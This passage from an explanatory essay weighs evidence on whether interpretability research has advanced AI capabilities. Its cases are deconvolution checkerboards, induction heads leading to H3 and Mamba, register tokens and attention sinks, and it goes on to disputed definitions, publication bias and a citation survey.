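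Olah's group had tried to use that information. In the first version of GoogLeNet, they found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curved surfaces, which suggested that adding neurons there might improve how well the network recognized shapes. Meanwhile, other researchers added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen further changes, and got much better results. The gap was smaller in the 2013 competition, where Howard almost matched the ZF entry without any visualization.

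### Checkerboards in generated images

Olah thought the best candidate for a case where interpretability improved capabilities was a paper he co-wrote, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). Pictures generated by neural networks often had a faint checkerboard pattern when viewed closely. The cause seemed to be deconvolution, the reversed filtering that image generators use to enlarge a small grid of activations into a picture. Zeiler and Fergus used the same operation in their deconvnet.

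Suppose a layer enlarges a row of activations, all equal to 1, using a filter of three weights, also all 1, at stride 2. Each activation adds a copy of the filter to the output, and the copies start two pixels apart, so every second pixel gets two contributions and the others get one. Away from the edges, the output alternates between 1 and 2, although the input was uniform. In two dimensions, pixels get one, two or four contributions, which makes a checkerboard. A network can learn weights that compensate for this, but it often doesn't.

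Instead of using deconvolution, Odena and colleagues had the network enlarge the grid by repeating each value, then apply an ordinary convolution. In the example, the enlarged row is all 1s and every output pixel is 3. The change removed the checkerboards in a variety of generators. The researchers had trouble getting a smoother method of enlargement to work, and they did not consider their fix final. It has remained in use, though, including in the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion, which enlarges its feature maps this way.

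This is a weaker example of inspecting a network's internals than the saturation study or ZFNet, because the fault was visible in the output and counting overlaps is enough to explain it. Olah also remarked that the success had more to do with getting models to do what people intend than with a standard benchmark.

### From induction heads to H3 and Mamba

People answered the 2023 challenge with the example of Hyena, a language model design that builds on H3. Both came out of work on replacing attention, which compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. State space models instead process the text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. In training, the computation they need for a text of length N grows roughly as N log N, so a 10,000-word text takes about 13 times as much as a 1,000-word text.

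The model updates its summary h with the rule h_new = A·h + B·x, where x is the current word and A and B stay fixed during reading. Because the rule is linear, the computer can process a whole text in parallel during training. But a fixed rule treats every word the same way, and early state space models were poor at looking up information from earlier in the text.

Researchers at Anthropic described the lookup mechanism in transformers in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". The H3 team tested its models on a simple version of this task, in which the model reads pairs such as a–2, b–7 and c–4, then is given b again and must output 7. The H3 paper describes a small attention model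 that can do this, "inspired by" the one in the induction heads paper. H3 adds operations that let a state space model do it too. The Hyena paper says in its acknowledgements that the work would not have been possible without research on understanding transformers.

According to the forum post on H3, neither design was likely to speed up AI much, and this type of architecture would probably not become the state of the art. But in December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a successor that recalculates A and B for each word. In a simplified version where the summary is a single number, A = e^−δ, and the model computes δ after reading each word. With δ = 0.01, it keeps 99% of the old summary and adds almost nothing from the new word. With δ = 5, it discards more than 99% of the old summary and starts again from the new word.

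Mamba roughly matched the best open transformer recipe of the time for a given amount of training computation, and it generated text much more efficiently. These results led Chan to write in March 2024 that this line of work was the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. His earlier argument, that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, now felt "substantially weaker" to him. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit. Researchers had long studied models on toy tasks, and the Mamba paper did not use the lookup measure from the induction heads paper.

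Layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text can't store an arbitrarily long passage word for word, so developers have mostly combined them with some attention. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, combine Mamba layers with attention. Chan's 2023 claim about persistence is therefore out of date for this family of designs, although someone might well have invented Mamba without knowing about induction heads.

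### Register tokens and attention sinks

Another of Potts's examples is closer to the ZFNet story. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta plotted the size of trained networks' tokens and saw bright specks in plain background areas. About 2% of the tokens in one leading model were roughly ten times as large as the rest. Simple classifiers trained on the large tokens could predict less about the patch itself than those trained on other tokens, but more about the whole image. The researchers inferred that the network was using uninformative patches as storage space.

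They gave the network a few spare tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, and trained it again, and the specks disappeared from the patches. Some of the models became much better at finding objects without labels, while image classification changed little. This is better evidence than the ZFNet paper provides, because the networks with and without registers differed in almost nothing else. Meta kept the registers in its next large vision model, DINOv3, in 2025. Other researchers found that year that adding an extra token to a finished network can absorb the specks without retraining, so the training change may not have been necessary.

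Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found a similar quirk in language models in 2023. They measured attention weights and saw that many heads direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those are. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, remove this constraint by adding a learned term to each head's softmax. If three tokens each have a logit of 0, an ordinary head gives each a weight of one third. With an extra term whose logit is 3, each token gets only about 0.04, and the extra term takes the rest. OpenAI cited the 2023 study but published no comparison with an ordinary softmax.

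Alibaba's Qwen team found a related fix in 2025 by searching first and inspecting the network afterward. The team trained about 30 variants of attention with learned gates in different places and compared their results. One of the best put a gate on each head's output. The researchers then looked inside the model for the reason and found that the share of attention going to the first token had dropped from about 47% to 5%. Inspection and search thus led to similar remedies for the same quirk, but there was better evidence that the remedy found by search improved the model.

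In 2026, Goodfire proposed using interpretability to guide training as it happens. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a clear commercial interest in the idea. It also organized, with Anthropic, the 2025 meeting for which Potts wrote his essay. The 2010s cases hardly test the proposal, because Glorot and Bengio, like Zeiler and Fergus, mostly inspected a network, changed the design and trained again from the start. The nearest precedents are ZFNet's rescaling of dominant filters and QK-Clip, but each is triggered by a single number and requires no understanding of what the filter or attention head does. A convincing test would compare training runs with and without the guidance, and would count the computation used for interpretability as part of the computing budget.

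### Three definitions behind the disagreement

Potts and Chan disagree more about what should count as evidence than about what happened. The table compares the main cases by what people examined, how good the resulting system was for its time, and whether the change lasted.

| Change | What people examined | Standing at the time | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier and He initialization | Gradients, followed by algebra | Used in ResNet, the 2015 winner | Related rules in language models |
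| ZFNet's first layer | Filters and deconvnet pictures | Third place in 2013 | In ResNet, but some later networks use larger strides |
| Clarifai's architecture | Deconvnet pictures | Winner in 2013 | Unknown, since Zeiler gave no details |
| Resizing before convolution | Generated images | No benchmark lead | In image generators |
| H3 and Mamba | Induction heads and toy tasks | Mamba matched transformers of its size | In hybrid language models |
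| Register tokens | Sizes of internal tokens | Improved a leading vision model | In DINOv3 |
| QK-Clip | Attention logits | Used in a trillion-parameter model | Too recent to judge |

One disagreement is over whether studying activation statistics counts as interpretability. Potts includes "free-form, ad hoc analyses" of how networks learn, which covers the saturation study, attention sinks and QK-Clip. Many researchers now use the word more narrowly, for work that explains which features or algorithms a network has learned. This narrower meaning includes ZFNet but not the initialization work. A participant in the H3 discussion suggested a definition in between, the use of anything other than inputs and outputs to predict or describe a model's behavior. That would include the 2010 gradient measurements but not the checkerboards, which people saw in the outputs.

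The broad meaning of interpretability makes Potts's case easier to prove but less interesting, because almost every developer prints a gradient norm at some point, and so nearly all progress would be partly due to interpretability. It also weakens the link to the safety worry, which is mainly about tools that reveal how a model thinks. Someone deciding whether to publish a new method for reading a model's goals learns little from the fact that variance calculations helped in 2015.

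People also disagree about whether leading a competition counts as being at the frontier. ImageNet was the main benchmark for image recognition in 2013, so Clarifai's win was a state-of-the-art result by ordinary standards. If Zeiler's account of the win is right, Chan's statement that no such case contributed to state-of-the-art models is false. But lowering the error rate on photographs by a few points did not make AI more capable in general, as larger language models later did, and Soares is worried about general gains of that kind.

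Persistence is the hardest of the three tests. ResNet still used ZFNet's first-layer settings two years later, but ConvNeXt did well without them in 2022. If being replaced made the original change a failure, AlexNet would be a failure too, since nobody builds competitive systems with its layers any more. A fix that lasts only a few years can still make the next advance happen sooner, as initialization did for ResNet. Whether interpretability speeds up AI depends more on the time gained than on how long a fix lasts, and none of the published cases include an estimate of the time gained.

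### Unpublished failures and citation counts

Potts writes that one could make "a very long list" of successes. As with ZFNet, such a list leaves out the inspections that didn't lead to improvements. Suppose 100 groups inspect their networks and ten find a way to improve the model. If all ten publish, but only nine of the other 90 do, more than half of the 19 published papers will report successes, even though only 10% of the groups succeeded.

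Olah has described one of the failures, from Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by feeding them only arithmetic expressions. He immediately found patterns and partial explanations, but they did not hold up when he went back to ordinary text, where the components he thought he had understood were often mainly doing other things. Someone who had redesigned a model based on the first explanation would probably have fixed the wrong part.

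This selection doesn't show whether inspection or trial and error works better, because failures of trial and error also go unpublished. The Qwen team reported on all the gates it tested, but most groups that try 30 variants describe only the one that worked. Companies may also keep their most useful findings secret. The published record therefore can't show how much effort an improvement takes with either method.

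Surveys avoid part of this problem because they don't start from a list of successes. In 2024, Marius Mosbach and colleagues studied how interpretability and analysis research had influenced natural language processing. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, surveyed 138 researchers, and read 556 papers to see how each one used interpretability findings. Other researchers cited interpretability work often, and most respondents considered it important for progress. Many new methods grew out of its findings, but the most influential papers outside the field tended to cite those findings without being driven by them.

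That last result is the most relevant to capabilities, and it agrees with Chan's reading of Mamba. The study is limited evidence about frontier models because it covers academic papers on language up to 2023. People who value interpretability may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.
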